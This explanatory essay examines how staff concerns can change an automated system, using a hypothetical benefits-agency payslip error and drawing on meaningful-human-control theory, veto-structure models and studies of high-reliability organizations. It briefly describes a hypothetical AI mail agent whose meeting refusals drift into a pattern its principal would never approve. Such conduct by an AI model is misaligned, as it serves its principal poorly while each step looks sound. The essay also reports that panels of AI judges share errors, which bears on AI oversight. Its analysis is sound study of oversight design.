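# How Organizations Let Staff Concerns Change What an Automated System Does

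## What does it mean for an automated system to respond to its members' reasons?

Organizations use automated systems to make or prepare many decisions, such as who receives a benefit, which applicants get an interview, and which payments look like fraud. The people who work with such a system often see good reasons for it to act differently, but often its behavior doesn't change. A channel is any standing arrangement through which one member's reasons can change what the organization's system does. A channel should give the system reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognize reasons and to act differently because of them.

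In this hypothetical case, a staff member responds to a reason but the automated system does not. A reviewer at a benefits agency checks a sample of files that the system has assessed. She notices that some employers print an employee's total pay for the year so far where most print the month's pay. The system reads the total as a monthly wage, so by June a cleaner appears to earn six times her real income and loses her support. The reviewer corrects the forty files on her desk, but the system goes on misreading thousands of others.

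The claim that an automated system responds to its members' reasons makes sense even if software cannot have reasons and an organization has no mind. Explaining how takes some theory, which began as an account of individual people.

### Recognizing a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first printed in 1998, asked what sort of control a person needs over an act to be responsible for it. Their answer, which they called guidance control, is that the mechanism behind the act, meaning the process of deciding that led to it, must be the person's own and must be moderately responsive to reasons.

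A person meets the ownership condition by seeing that her decisions have effects and that others may react to her because of them. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion defeat this condition. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it afterwards. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which extended the theory to machines, gives this example, and it fits an agency that settles claims by software rather well.

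Responsiveness consists of receptivity, which is recognizing reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. The theory requires more receptivity than reactivity. Veluwenkamp (2022) writes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the mechanism must lead the person to recognize the relevant reasons in many circumstances, and to act on some reasons in some circumstances. A person can be receptive without being reactive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who sees that somebody in the street needs help and agrees that he ought to go out, but cannot make himself do it.

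An organization can end up in the agoraphobic's position for more ordinary reasons. In a person, the same mind recognizes a reason and acts on it. In the benefits agency, the reviewer recognizes the problem, but the rule for reading payslips sits in software that an outside supplier may maintain under a contract she has never seen. Every reviewer on her floor may know about the running totals, and someone may even keep a spreadsheet of them. The agency would then be highly receptive to the problem, but its system would not react to it.

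*Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) centres on the philosopher Alfred Mele's objection that the weak standard of reactivity, which requires only acting on some reason in some circumstance, is inadequate. Whatever its merits for people, the standard seems too easy for organizations to meet. An agency that rewrote its software once, under a court order, would meet it, but the reviewer would learn very little from that about her chances of getting the software changed.

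### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote about autonomous weapons, where the worry was a "responsibility gap" in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. Their main idea was to treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They defined the system to include the software, its operators, its interfaces and the institutions around it. They then adapted the two conditions of guidance control into two necessary conditions for what they call meaningful human control.

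Tracking is the condition that a system's behavior varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. For the payslips, this means the system would record $1,500 if the cleaner earned $1,500 this month, and $1,800 if she earned $1,800.

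A run of correct results cannot show that a system passes the test, because the test concerns what the system would do in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. The payslip system has the same defect because it reads the running total instead of the month's pay. The two figures are the same in January, so every payslip that month is correct and an audit then would find nothing wrong.

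A system has to track people's reasons as well as facts, so that if the reasons of the relevant people changed, its behavior would change too. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and stays put when only the humidity changes. The comparison also helps identify what a system is tracking when it tracks the wrong thing. For example, an agency that changes its software after every hostile newspaper story, but never after a reviewer's memo, is tracking publicity.

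Tracing is the condition that a system's behavior can be traced to at least one person who both understands it and can answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because nobody in either group meets both requirements. In the benefits agency, the supplier's engineer may know that the program expects a single payslip layout, while the director who signs for the results believes that it can read payslips in general.

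Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the tracing condition is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, not to find someone to blame. The same condition matters for a channel that carries staff concerns. If a concern reaches someone who understands the program but feels no responsibility for the outcome, or who feels responsible but doesn't understand the program, it will probably go no further.

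The reviewer understands the fault better than anyone but has no authority over the reading rule. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, it would be unfair to blame her for the thousands of files she never saw. She still has a duty as an operator to check whether the system allows her to do what she ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give operators this obligation, and they give designers a matching one not to make such checks unduly difficult.

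### Near reasons, distant reasons and several controllers

A driver who steers her car right intends to turn the wheel, but she may also intend to leave the highway, get home and be rested for work in the morning. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. Near (or proximal) reasons are simple and usually close in time to the action, while distant (or distal) reasons are broader and include plans, values and the norms of a society.

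A system can respond perfectly to people's near reasons but fail to respond to their distant ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car's sensors missed a lorry crossing the road while the driver was relying on the autopilot. If he had braked in time, the car would have stopped, so it was responsive to his near intentions. But it was not built to respond to his plan to arrive alive once he had stopped paying attention. Similarly, when the reviewer in the benefits system types a new figure into a file, the file changes at once, which satisfies her near reason. Her distant reason, that people should receive what the law entitles them to, has no effect on the program.

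The scale also allows several controllers at once. A vehicle can track the reasons of a driver, a road designer and a legislature, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a company or a state can be in control too. When these reasons conflict, a rule is needed to choose among them. They sketch one as an illustration: the vehicle sets aside any near reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then follows the nearest reason that remains. In their example, a tired driver wants to pass the scene of an accident, but his car pulls over because the legal duty to help takes priority over his plan to go home. They stress that other rules are possible, including ones that favor the driver.

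Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argued that responsiveness belongs to the whole system, and that the people inside it can supply it. A payslip program does not need to understand fairness if someone who does can get the program changed. This answers the objection that software cannot understand reasons well enough to rank them, and the answer does not depend on how good the software is. The objection is also weaker than it once was.

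### Whose reasons, and which ones

This leaves open whose reasons a system ought to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human reasons. A system may ignore its operators in some circumstances and still be under meaningful human control, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others along the chain. A system under such control may also serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it. By the same logic, if a director left the payslip fault in place because they wanted fewer people on benefits, the system would track the director's reasons very well. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio likewise leave the choice of reasons to normative argument, on which reasonable people may disagree.

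Veluwenkamp separates motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires a person acts on, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favor of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. A person can be wrong about the facts or about what they count in favor of.

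He bases his argument that systems must track normative reasons on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the source of the idea of tracking. In that theory, an addict who acts on her motivating reasons still lacks control, because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. So responsiveness in the theory cannot mean responsiveness to motives. If that theory justifies tracking, then tracking must also mean tracking good reasons, and a system that merely followed what its users happened to want would not qualify.

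A channel for staff concerns therefore has to sort good reasons from bad as well as transmit them. Suppose a second reviewer at the agency writes a memo asking that the system stop sending him the files of self-employed claimants, which take the longest. He may wrongly believe that those files rarely contain errors, or he may know that they contain most of the errors and think his own tedium matters more. His memo is as sincere as his colleague's about the payslips, and it travels by the same route. If the channel turned both memos into new rules, the system would respond to whoever writes memos, whether or not their reasons were good. Sorting the reasons takes evidence about the files and someone competent to weigh it.

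Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that a system that tracks only good reasons can be overbearing. For example, a gambler tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but many people would object to a car that refused. This objection is fair for private choices but weaker inside an agency, where the reviewers' wishes concern other people's money.

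Kozlovski's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that good reasons often fail to identify a single best course, and no common unit exists for weighing them. For example, when the agency decides how much proof of income to demand, strict rules stop more false claims and lenient ones spare more honest claimants, and careful people could defend either. Sorting the reasons can eliminate the bad ones without settling the question. Someone with authority then has to choose, and should take responsibility for the result as a choice. The payslip fault is easier to resolve because there is no reason to read a yearly total as a monthly wage.

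Veluwenkamp also saw a problem with his own conclusion. Classical utilitarians hold that a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. If they are right, no set of reasons belongs to the operator as opposed to the designer, and tracking cannot show who is responsible. He would rely on tracing alone for that. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that roles tie reasons to people. For example, a confidentiality rule binds a manager as a member of her institution. On either view, the fact about the payslips counts equally in favor of a new reading rule whatever the rank of the person who reports it, though rank may determine who has to act.

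### Overrides, system changes and four kinds of channel

In an override, a person replaces the system's output in a single case. A system change, such as a new rule, a retrained model or a withdrawal from use, affects all later cases. The reviewer made forty overrides and no system changes. Overrides do not necessarily lead to system changes, and evidence is needed to establish whether they do in practice.

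Some faults show up only across many cases. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that handles a research leader's mail and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a sound local reason, such as a full slot or a minor topic. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, a pattern she would never have approved. No single refusal calls for an override. As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose a written agenda of purposes, limits and values, which she revises after inspecting the pattern. Each revision that takes effect is a system change. The agenda also contains triggers that make the agent hand a matter back to a person, for instance when it is uncertain. Such a trigger could easily miss the payslips, because a program can read the wrong number without registering any uncertainty.

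Concerns like the reviewer's therefore need routes that start with people, and organizations have developed four main kinds. An escalation path is a set route for passing a concern to someone with more authority. Formal rights in a decision include a dissent right, which entitles a member to have their disagreement recorded and answered but not to block the decision, and a veto right, which lets one person or body block it alone. Stop-work authority lets workers of any rank halt an activity they judge unsafe. A whistleblower route is a protected way to report a concern outside the ordinary chain of command, inside or outside the organization.

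If the reviewer could halt the payslip program, no more claimants would lose support because of a misread total, but every other claimant would have to wait while it was stopped, and its rule for reading payslips would still be wrong. A memo sent up the escalation path could get the rule rewritten if it reached someone who understood the fault and had the authority to fix it.

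## By what steps does one person's concern become a change in the system?

The reviewer at the benefits agency knows that the program mistakes some year-to-date totals for monthly wages. For her knowledge to change the program and for her to learn that it did, six things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the fault. A reviewer who sees only the wage the program extracted, and never the payslip, would miss it.
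2. She tells someone. She could also correct her forty files and say nothing.
3. Her concern reaches a person with authority over the program. Her team leader probably can't order the supplier to rewrite its software.
4. That person weighs the concern on its merits, which means looking at payslips and ignoring the reviewer's pay grade.
5. The decision leads to an action that really alters the system. A new reading rule would do that, but an email asking staff to watch out for running totals would leave the program as it was.
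6. The reviewer hears what happened and why.

No study established this sequence. It organizes the evidence by step, because research on why employees stay silent covers a different step from research on whether their corrections reach the software. Channels also differ in which steps they shorten. A worker with stop-work authority can halt the work when she notices a danger, without persuading anybody first. A whistleblower route gives her another way to reach someone with authority when her own managers are the obstacle.

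### Why many concerns fail even when each step usually works

If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all six is about 26% (0.8^6). At 90% per step, it is about 53%. A manager who examined any one step would find it fairly reliable, yet about half or more of all concerns would fail at some step.

Hearing back cannot affect the concern that prompted the reply, and over the other five steps the figures are 33% and 59%. But a reviewer who never learns what became of her memo may be less likely to write another. She may also be the person best placed to notice that the new reading rule still fails on some employers' payslips, and she can't check a repair that nobody told her about.

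The steps are unlikely to be equally reliable. Suppose five of them succeed 95% of the time, but concerns reach someone with authority only 20% of the time. About 15% of concerns would then get through all six steps. Perfecting the five reliable steps would raise that to 20%, while improving the weak one to 40% would double it to 31%. An agency would therefore gain very little from training its staff to speak up if the real obstacle is a supplier's contract.

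The steps are also not independent, because a concern that is easy to prove tends to do well at every step. If half of all concerns were easy to prove and always passed each step, and the other half were hard to prove and passed each step 60% of the time, the average pass rate would still be 80%, but about 52% of concerns would get all the way through. Fewer than 5% of the hard-to-prove concerns would do so, and an agency that looked only at its overall rate would not see this.

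### When a pause is worth its cost

The person who weighs a concern has to decide what to do while she is unsure whether it is true, and a simple calculation helps.

Let C be the cost of pausing the payslip program, H the harm that a pause would avert, and p the chance that the concern is right. If the agency pauses, it pays C whatever the truth turns out to be. If it carries on, it loses H with probability p, so its expected loss is p × H. Pausing is cheaper when p × H is greater than C, which gives the threshold:

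p > C/H

If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent $5 million of harm should the reviewer be right, it is worthwhile when the reviewer has more than a 1% chance of being right. The director could therefore have good reason to stop the program even while thinking the reviewer is almost certainly mistaken.

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. In *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, Kohn (2009) counts treatment as a loss only when the patient turns out to be healthy. His threshold is C/(B + C), where C is the loss from treating a healthy patient and B is the loss from failing to treat a sick one. This formula suits the agency if a real fault would force it to stop the program for repairs anyway, because then only a needless pause counts as a loss. With the figures above, the threshold is 0.99%, practically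 the same as under C/H. The difference grows as the loss from a pause approaches the harm. If the two were equal, the agency could never pause under C/H, but under Kohn's formula it could pause when the probability of a fault was above 50%.

Often there is a third option, to look more closely before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. For the agency, a test might mean pulling a few dozen payslips from the archive and comparing them with the wages on file. If that cost $500 and settled the matter, it would be the best choice whenever the chance of a fault was between about 0.01% and 99%. This assumes that harm doesn't accumulate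 during the test, which is reasonable if the test takes an afternoon but not if it has to wait three months for the supplier's next release.

The threshold rule treats each alarm as if it were the only one, so it misses the effects of repeated alarms. If concerns of a certain kind are right 2% of the time and the agency stops for all of them, it would pause fifty times, at a total cost of $2.5 million, for each $5 million fault it caught. The pauses would cost less than the fault, but staff would face forty-nine false alarms for every real one, and they might well begin to ignore the alarms or find ways around the pauses. Repetition also affects p itself. Once someone has compared the payslips and found nothing wrong, the same worry a week later is much less likely to be right than it was the first time.

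A pause can also do harm. If stopping the program delayed payments to 20,000 claimants, and each delay did $50 of damage through late fees and borrowing, the pause would cost a further $1 million and the threshold would rise from 1% to 21%. A narrower pause, covering only payslips from employers that print running totals, would lower the threshold. H should include only harm that the pause prevents. If the agency restarted the program after a week with the same reading rule, it would only have postponed most of the damage.

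The formula also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. The cost of a pause comes out of the director's budget, while the claimants bear most of the harm. A director who compared only the costs in the agency's accounts would demand far more than 1% certainty, even without doubting the reviewer's honesty or competence.

### How many people should have a veto?

An organization that fears harmful changes to its systems may ask several people to approve each change. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two extreme approval structures. A project goes ahead in a hierarchy only if every level approves it, and in a polyarchy as soon as any one unit does. Everyone in the model wants the same thing but makes mistakes, and the structure determines how those mistakes combine.

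In their model, a hierarchy gives every level a veto. If one reviewer passes a proposal with probability p, then n reviewers with independent judgments all pass it with probability p multiplied by itself n times. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, which can require any number of approvals from one to all. Suppose that each reviewer passes 95% of safe proposals and 40% of harmful ones. The results for different rules are:

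| Rule | Safe proposals passed | Harmful proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 95% | 40% |
| Any one of three can approve | 99.99% | 78.4% |
| Two of three must approve | 99.3% | 35.2% |
| All three must approve, so each has a veto | 85.7% | 6.4% |

Going from one reviewer to three, each with a veto, cuts the number of harmful proposals that get through by more than four-fifths, but it also nearly triples the share of safe proposals turned down, from 5% to 14.3%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common harmful proposals are and how much damage they do. If 100 proposals in every 1,000 are harmful, the two extra reviewers block about 34 more harmful proposals and 83 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful proposal does at least two and a half times as much damage as a safe one does good. A fourth veto would block about four more harmful proposals and 39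 more safe ones, so the damage would have to be ten times the good. Sah and Stiglitz reach the same conclusion in general terms, finding that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when proposals are better and reviews cost more.

Vetoes can help or hinder staff concerns, depending on what they apply to. When the payslip program was first proposed, three veto holders might have caught the fault. But the same vetoes can also block the reviewer's new reading rule. If the supplier, the legal department and the finance office must each sign off on a change, and each independently approves 80% of good changes, only 51% of good changes survive, and faulty software can stay in use. Hierarchies are also slow because each level waits for the one below. Sah and Stiglitz found that hierarchies lose the most from delay when each extra review in a sequence takes time. An agency could sensibly require several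 approvals to launch a program and only one to halt it.

Stop-work authority is the extreme case, since a single objection halts the work. If twenty workers can each halt a process, and each would wrongly do so on 1% of safe days, the process will run uninterrupted on about 82% of safe days. In practice, workers may not be nearly that ready to stop work.

All these figures assume that reviewers work just as carefully when others are reviewing the same proposal, which Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge may not be true in general. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues will also look at a proposal may give it less attention. If this led each of the three to pass 74% of harmful proposals instead of 40%, together they would let through about as many as one careful reviewer.

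### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The gain from extra vetoes also depends on reviewers making different mistakes. If all three approve and reject exactly the same proposals, they pass 95% of the safe ones and 40% of the harmful ones, just as one reviewer would.

This now matters in practice because organizations use panels of AI models to check facts, code and decisions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds shared errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. Li and Hai then collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve or reject items such as computer programs and solutions to math problems. When they ran the same model several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated. Among openly downloadable models from different families, the correlation between the underlying judgments averaged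 about 0.6. If three veto holders with the error rates in the table were correlated to that degree, Li and Hai's model implies that they would pass about 19% of harmful proposals, compared with 6.4% if their errors were independent and 40% for a single reviewer.

Larger panels have the same problem. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority vote sometimes missed a correct answer that the panel had produced.

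People tend to make the same mistakes too, particularly when they work from the same information. If the agency's three veto holders each received a summary giving the cleaner's monthly wage as six times its real value, all three would probably approve the decision to end her support. Having one person check the payslip would help more than adding veto holders who read the same summary. An organization picking veto holders should therefore ask what each of them will see that the others won't.

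### How a vote can lose the reasons

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each reviewer passes on only a yes or a no, which loses the rest of what she has learned even when nobody miscounts.

Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether to pause the payslip program. They agree that a pause is right if the program is misreading payslips and if an error of that kind would do enough harm to justify one, and that otherwise it is wrong. They answer as follows:

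| | Is the program misreading payslips? | Would such an error do enough harm? | Pause the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group votes two to one that the program is misreading payslips, and two to one that such misreading would do enough harm to justify acting. It then votes two to one against acting, so its decisions are inconsistent even though each reviewer's votes are consistent.

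This is the discursive dilemma, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit described and generalized in a 2002 paper. *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012) describes that paper as a main point of reference for a large literature. List and Pettit proved that no method, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives them equal weight and treats every question the same way.

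An organization therefore has to choose what people vote on. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit says members can debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or they can vote on the premises and let those votes determine the conclusion. The agency would keep running the program under the conclusion-centered procedure and pause it under the premise-centered one. If the minutes recorded only the 2–1 vote against a pause, the director would never learn that most of the reviewers believed the program was faulty.

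Voting on the premises can be less cautious than voting on the conclusion. *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, also by Pettit, gives an example in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only the inadmissible evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two judges want a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground, so a vote on the premises would deny the retrial. The same could happen at the agency if one reviewer found only the payslip fault, another found only a fault in the treatment of self-employed claimants, and either fault was reason enough to stop.

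Voting on premises also gives people an incentive to misreport what they believe. Reviewer B, who opposes a pause, could get his way by denying that the program misreads payslips, even though he believes it does. The agency would do better not to vote on that question, because it is a matter of fact that a sample from the archive can settle. A vote or a decision by the director makes more sense for judging how much harm justifies a pause. Either way, whoever decides needs to see each reviewer's answers to both questions as well as her final yes or no.

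### What happens while nobody has decided

Many concerns will stall at one of the six steps, so the system's default in the meantime matters a great deal. It can run until someone proves that it is dangerous, or stop until someone shows that it is safe.

The default determines who has to do the persuading. If the payslip program runs until someone proves it faulty, that job falls to a reviewer who has forty files to finish and no access to the code, and the program keeps running if the concern gets lost on the way up. If the program stops until someone shows that it is safe, the job falls to the director and the supplier, who have the code, the budget and a strong interest in restarting it. They then have a reason to track down a lost concern.

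Demanding proof also sets a standard far above the stopping threshold. If the costs justify a pause at a 1% chance of a fault, but the director insists on being 95% sure, the agency will keep the program running at every probability in between, when it should stop. At a 50% chance of a fault, it would be accepting an expected loss of $2.5 million to save $50,000.

The burden of proof is especially hard to meet when the person raising a concern needs the organization's help to get the evidence. In January 2003, NASA engineers feared that a piece of foam had damaged the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and they wanted images of the wing in orbit. Managers would not pursue the images until the engineers showed that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe, but the engineers needed the images to show that. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

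The opposite default, stopping a system until it is shown to be safe, has drawbacks. Nobody can show that a program will never misread a payslip, so an agency that required such proof would never run one, and people might wait months for clerks to work out their benefits by hand. The standard has to be one that a safe system could meet, such as an error rate below an agreed level on a sample of recent files. Stopping by default is also easier to justify before a system is in use, when fewer people depend on it. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, bars it from deploying models above a certain level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks.

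For systems already in operation, a time limit can combine the two defaults. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes a rule that teams should pause activity after a high-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was false. The benefits agency could allow longer, perhaps two working days, because its errors do damage more slowly. It could also apply the stricter default only to the decisions that do the damage. While the reviewer's concern was open, the program could keep approving claims and paying people, but it could not end anyone's support until a member of staff had looked at the payslip. The cleaner would keep her benefits, though the agency would overpay some claimants for a few weeks.

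## What did studies of high-reliability organizations find about who may halt operations?

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work stops before anyone has proved that it should. Crews on US aircraft carriers already worked this way in the 1980s, when researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, went to sea to watch them.

High-reliability organizations run hazardous operations with far fewer serious failures than their risks would suggest. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that certain technologies make catastrophic accidents inevitable. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist, wanted to find and explain exceptions. They chose the Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the electric utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) because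 failures there could be disastrous but were rare.

The researchers worked mainly by watching. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value, because both work only if the researcher already knows roughly what is going on. Members of the group followed two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea.

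### Who could stop flight operations

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts report that officers and crew on an aircraft carrier usually ran flight operations as if the organization were nearly flat, even though its formal hierarchy is steep and its officers have far stronger means of enforcing an order than any civilian manager. The researchers had expected a carrier to run on formal orders and salutes. Instead, officers and crew planned the next day's flying by arguing, in person and by phone, over maintenance, weapons, training and flight time. They asked a superior for a direct order only when they reached an impasse, which was rare.

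Rank still mattered. Everyone's place in the hierarchy was settled, so officers had less reason to hoard information or undermine one another. Many officers were also new to their jobs and had to learn the details from senior enlisted specialists whom they outranked.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately, in the proper circumstances, without first asking a superior. His superiors might later criticize his judgment, but they would not penalize him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him in public if he was right. Rochlin and colleagues explain that events on the deck can happen too quickly for an appeal up the chain of command. The obligation probably matters as much as the authority, because it requires a sailor to justify keeping quiet, when he might otherwise feel he had to justify stopping a landing.

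### How one sailor's reason changes a landing

An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable stretched across the deck, and an engine below deck brings the aircraft to a halt. There are four engines in separate compartments, and a different team sets each one by hand for the speed and weight of the incoming aircraft. If the weight setting is too high, the cable can tear out the tailhook, and if it is too low, the plane can roll off the deck into the sea.

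The settings therefore go out over a communications net where up to a dozen people may be listening. People repeat them in the control tower and on the platform where the landing signal officer guides pilots in. Experienced people on the net listen for anything that departs from the routine rather than following every word.

Suppose a junior sailor hears a weight that is too low for the approaching aircraft and says so over the net. The landing signal officer tells the pilot to abort, and the pilot climbs away and circles while the teams correct the arresting-gear engines. This takes seconds, and nobody has to establish first that the sailor is right. Superiors weigh his concern afterwards, whereas in the benefits agency someone with authority has to weigh the reviewer's concern before anything changes.

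The stopping threshold shows why this order makes sense. If another circuit costs $5,000 in fuel and delay, and a crash would cost $50 million, a halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is above 0.01%. It would therefore be worth obeying a sailor who was right only once in a thousand times. The calculation would change if the aircraft were low on fuel, because circling would then be dangerous too.

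In April 1987 the Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings had required about a million engine settings, and the crew had no record of a setting error that caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. But the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody can tell from these figures how often a junior sailor's call saved an aircraft, or how often a sailor noticed something and stayed silent.

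An aborted landing is also only an override, since the next aircraft arrives under the same procedures. Changing the system took longer, because the Navy usually altered a procedure only after a unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement at sea. Many individual innovations disappeared when the people behind them rotated to other posts. The payslip reviewer needs a change to the system, and the carriers were much less remarkable at making those than at allowing overrides.

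A sailor could stop an aircraft from landing immediately, but had no authority over the schedule and no similar way to act on a concern that the crew needed more practice. Rochlin and colleagues observed one carrier that lost two weeks of training to cost-cutting. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. The researchers describe the Navy as a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that it is not ready until the situation is already dangerous.

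### Deference to expertise

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, later condensed the findings into five principles with Kathleen Sutcliffe. According to Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, people in reliable organizations:

1. treat small lapses as signs of larger trouble (preoccupation with failure);
2. distrust simple explanations (reluctance to simplify);
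3. pay close attention to front-line work (sensitivity to operations);
4. prepare to contain and recover from the errors they fail to prevent (commitment to resilience);
5. let the people who know most about a problem decide what to do about it, whatever their rank (deference to expertise).

The fifth principle bears most directly on who may halt operations, and Weick and Sutcliffe illustrate it with a failure. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico lit a controlled fire to clear 300 acres of hazardous growth near Los Alamos. At three in the morning, with six people left to hold a surprisingly active fire, the man in charge asked the regional dispatcher for a fresh crew of twenty. The dispatcher said he couldn't approve this and would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at seven. When the two sides spoke again, the dispatch office refused to release a crew until someone declared that the fire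 had escaped, although the man in charge wanted the crew to prevent an escape. Help arrived at eleven, the fire escaped at one, and two days later high winds drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

The dispatcher deferred to his supervisor rather than to the man in charge at the fire, who understood it. Investigators never determined whether that man had argued his case hard enough, but under the fifth principle he should not have needed to argue very hard.

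Deference to expertise gives a decision to the people who know most about the problem, rather than to everyone. A vote would have given the dispatcher, who could not see the fire, as much say as the man fighting it. On a carrier, any sailor on deck may stop flight operations, but a junior sailor may not start them. The shift in authority is also temporary. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, describe "nested authority", in which an organization runs by rank during routine operations and by experience when demands rise.

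Expertise also differs from seniority. Weick and Sutcliffe point out that people can repeat the same experience many times and learn little from it. In the benefits agency, the reviewer who compared the payslips is the expert on whether the program misreads them, even if she started last month. Her expertise gives her no special claim to decide how much proof of income the agency should demand.

People can also defer too much. Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, took over at Los Alamos on the first morning. Weick and Sutcliffe raise the remote possibility that others watched the fire less carefully because they assumed he would notice anything wrong. Office staff could likewise become less watchful when their software is nearly always right.

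Even people with a clear duty to speak up may stay silent. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing boat. *HRO Has Prominent History* (Roberts, 2003) attributes the collision partly to a sonar operator and a control technician who did not question their captain, although their job descriptions required them to. Both served in the same navy as the carrier crews. Many industrial firms have since given their workers similar authority to stop work, and the collision is a reason to ask whether those workers use it.

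### How strong is the evidence?

The Berkeley group chose organizations for their success, and Roberts acknowledges that most later research in the field did the same. The group therefore had no unsafe ships to compare with the safe ones. Suppose nine in ten safe ships let any sailor halt flight operations. That would be good evidence for the practice if only two in ten unsafe ships allowed it, but no evidence if nine in ten did. Studying successes can suggest that a practice is necessary, though three cases are very few, but it cannot show that the practice is sufficient. Dekker and colleagues report that La Porte made a similar point in 1996. He thought the traits the group had found might be necessary but not sufficient, and that other organizations could not simply copy them.

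The units that the group studied were also unusual within their own organizations, so their reliability is little evidence of how reliable the rest of the organization was. On a carrier, the navigation bridge followed more formal and traditional rules than flight operations did. The Enterprise, which had an excellent record of landings, ran aground on a rock off San Diego. PG&E, which ran the nuclear plant that the group studied, also owned a gas pipeline that later exploded in San Bruno, California.

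According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Over that period, the Navy adopted angled decks, better landing aids and radar control of approaches, and ended up operating far fewer aircraft. Nobody has separated the effect of letting junior sailors stop a landing from the effects of everything else.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

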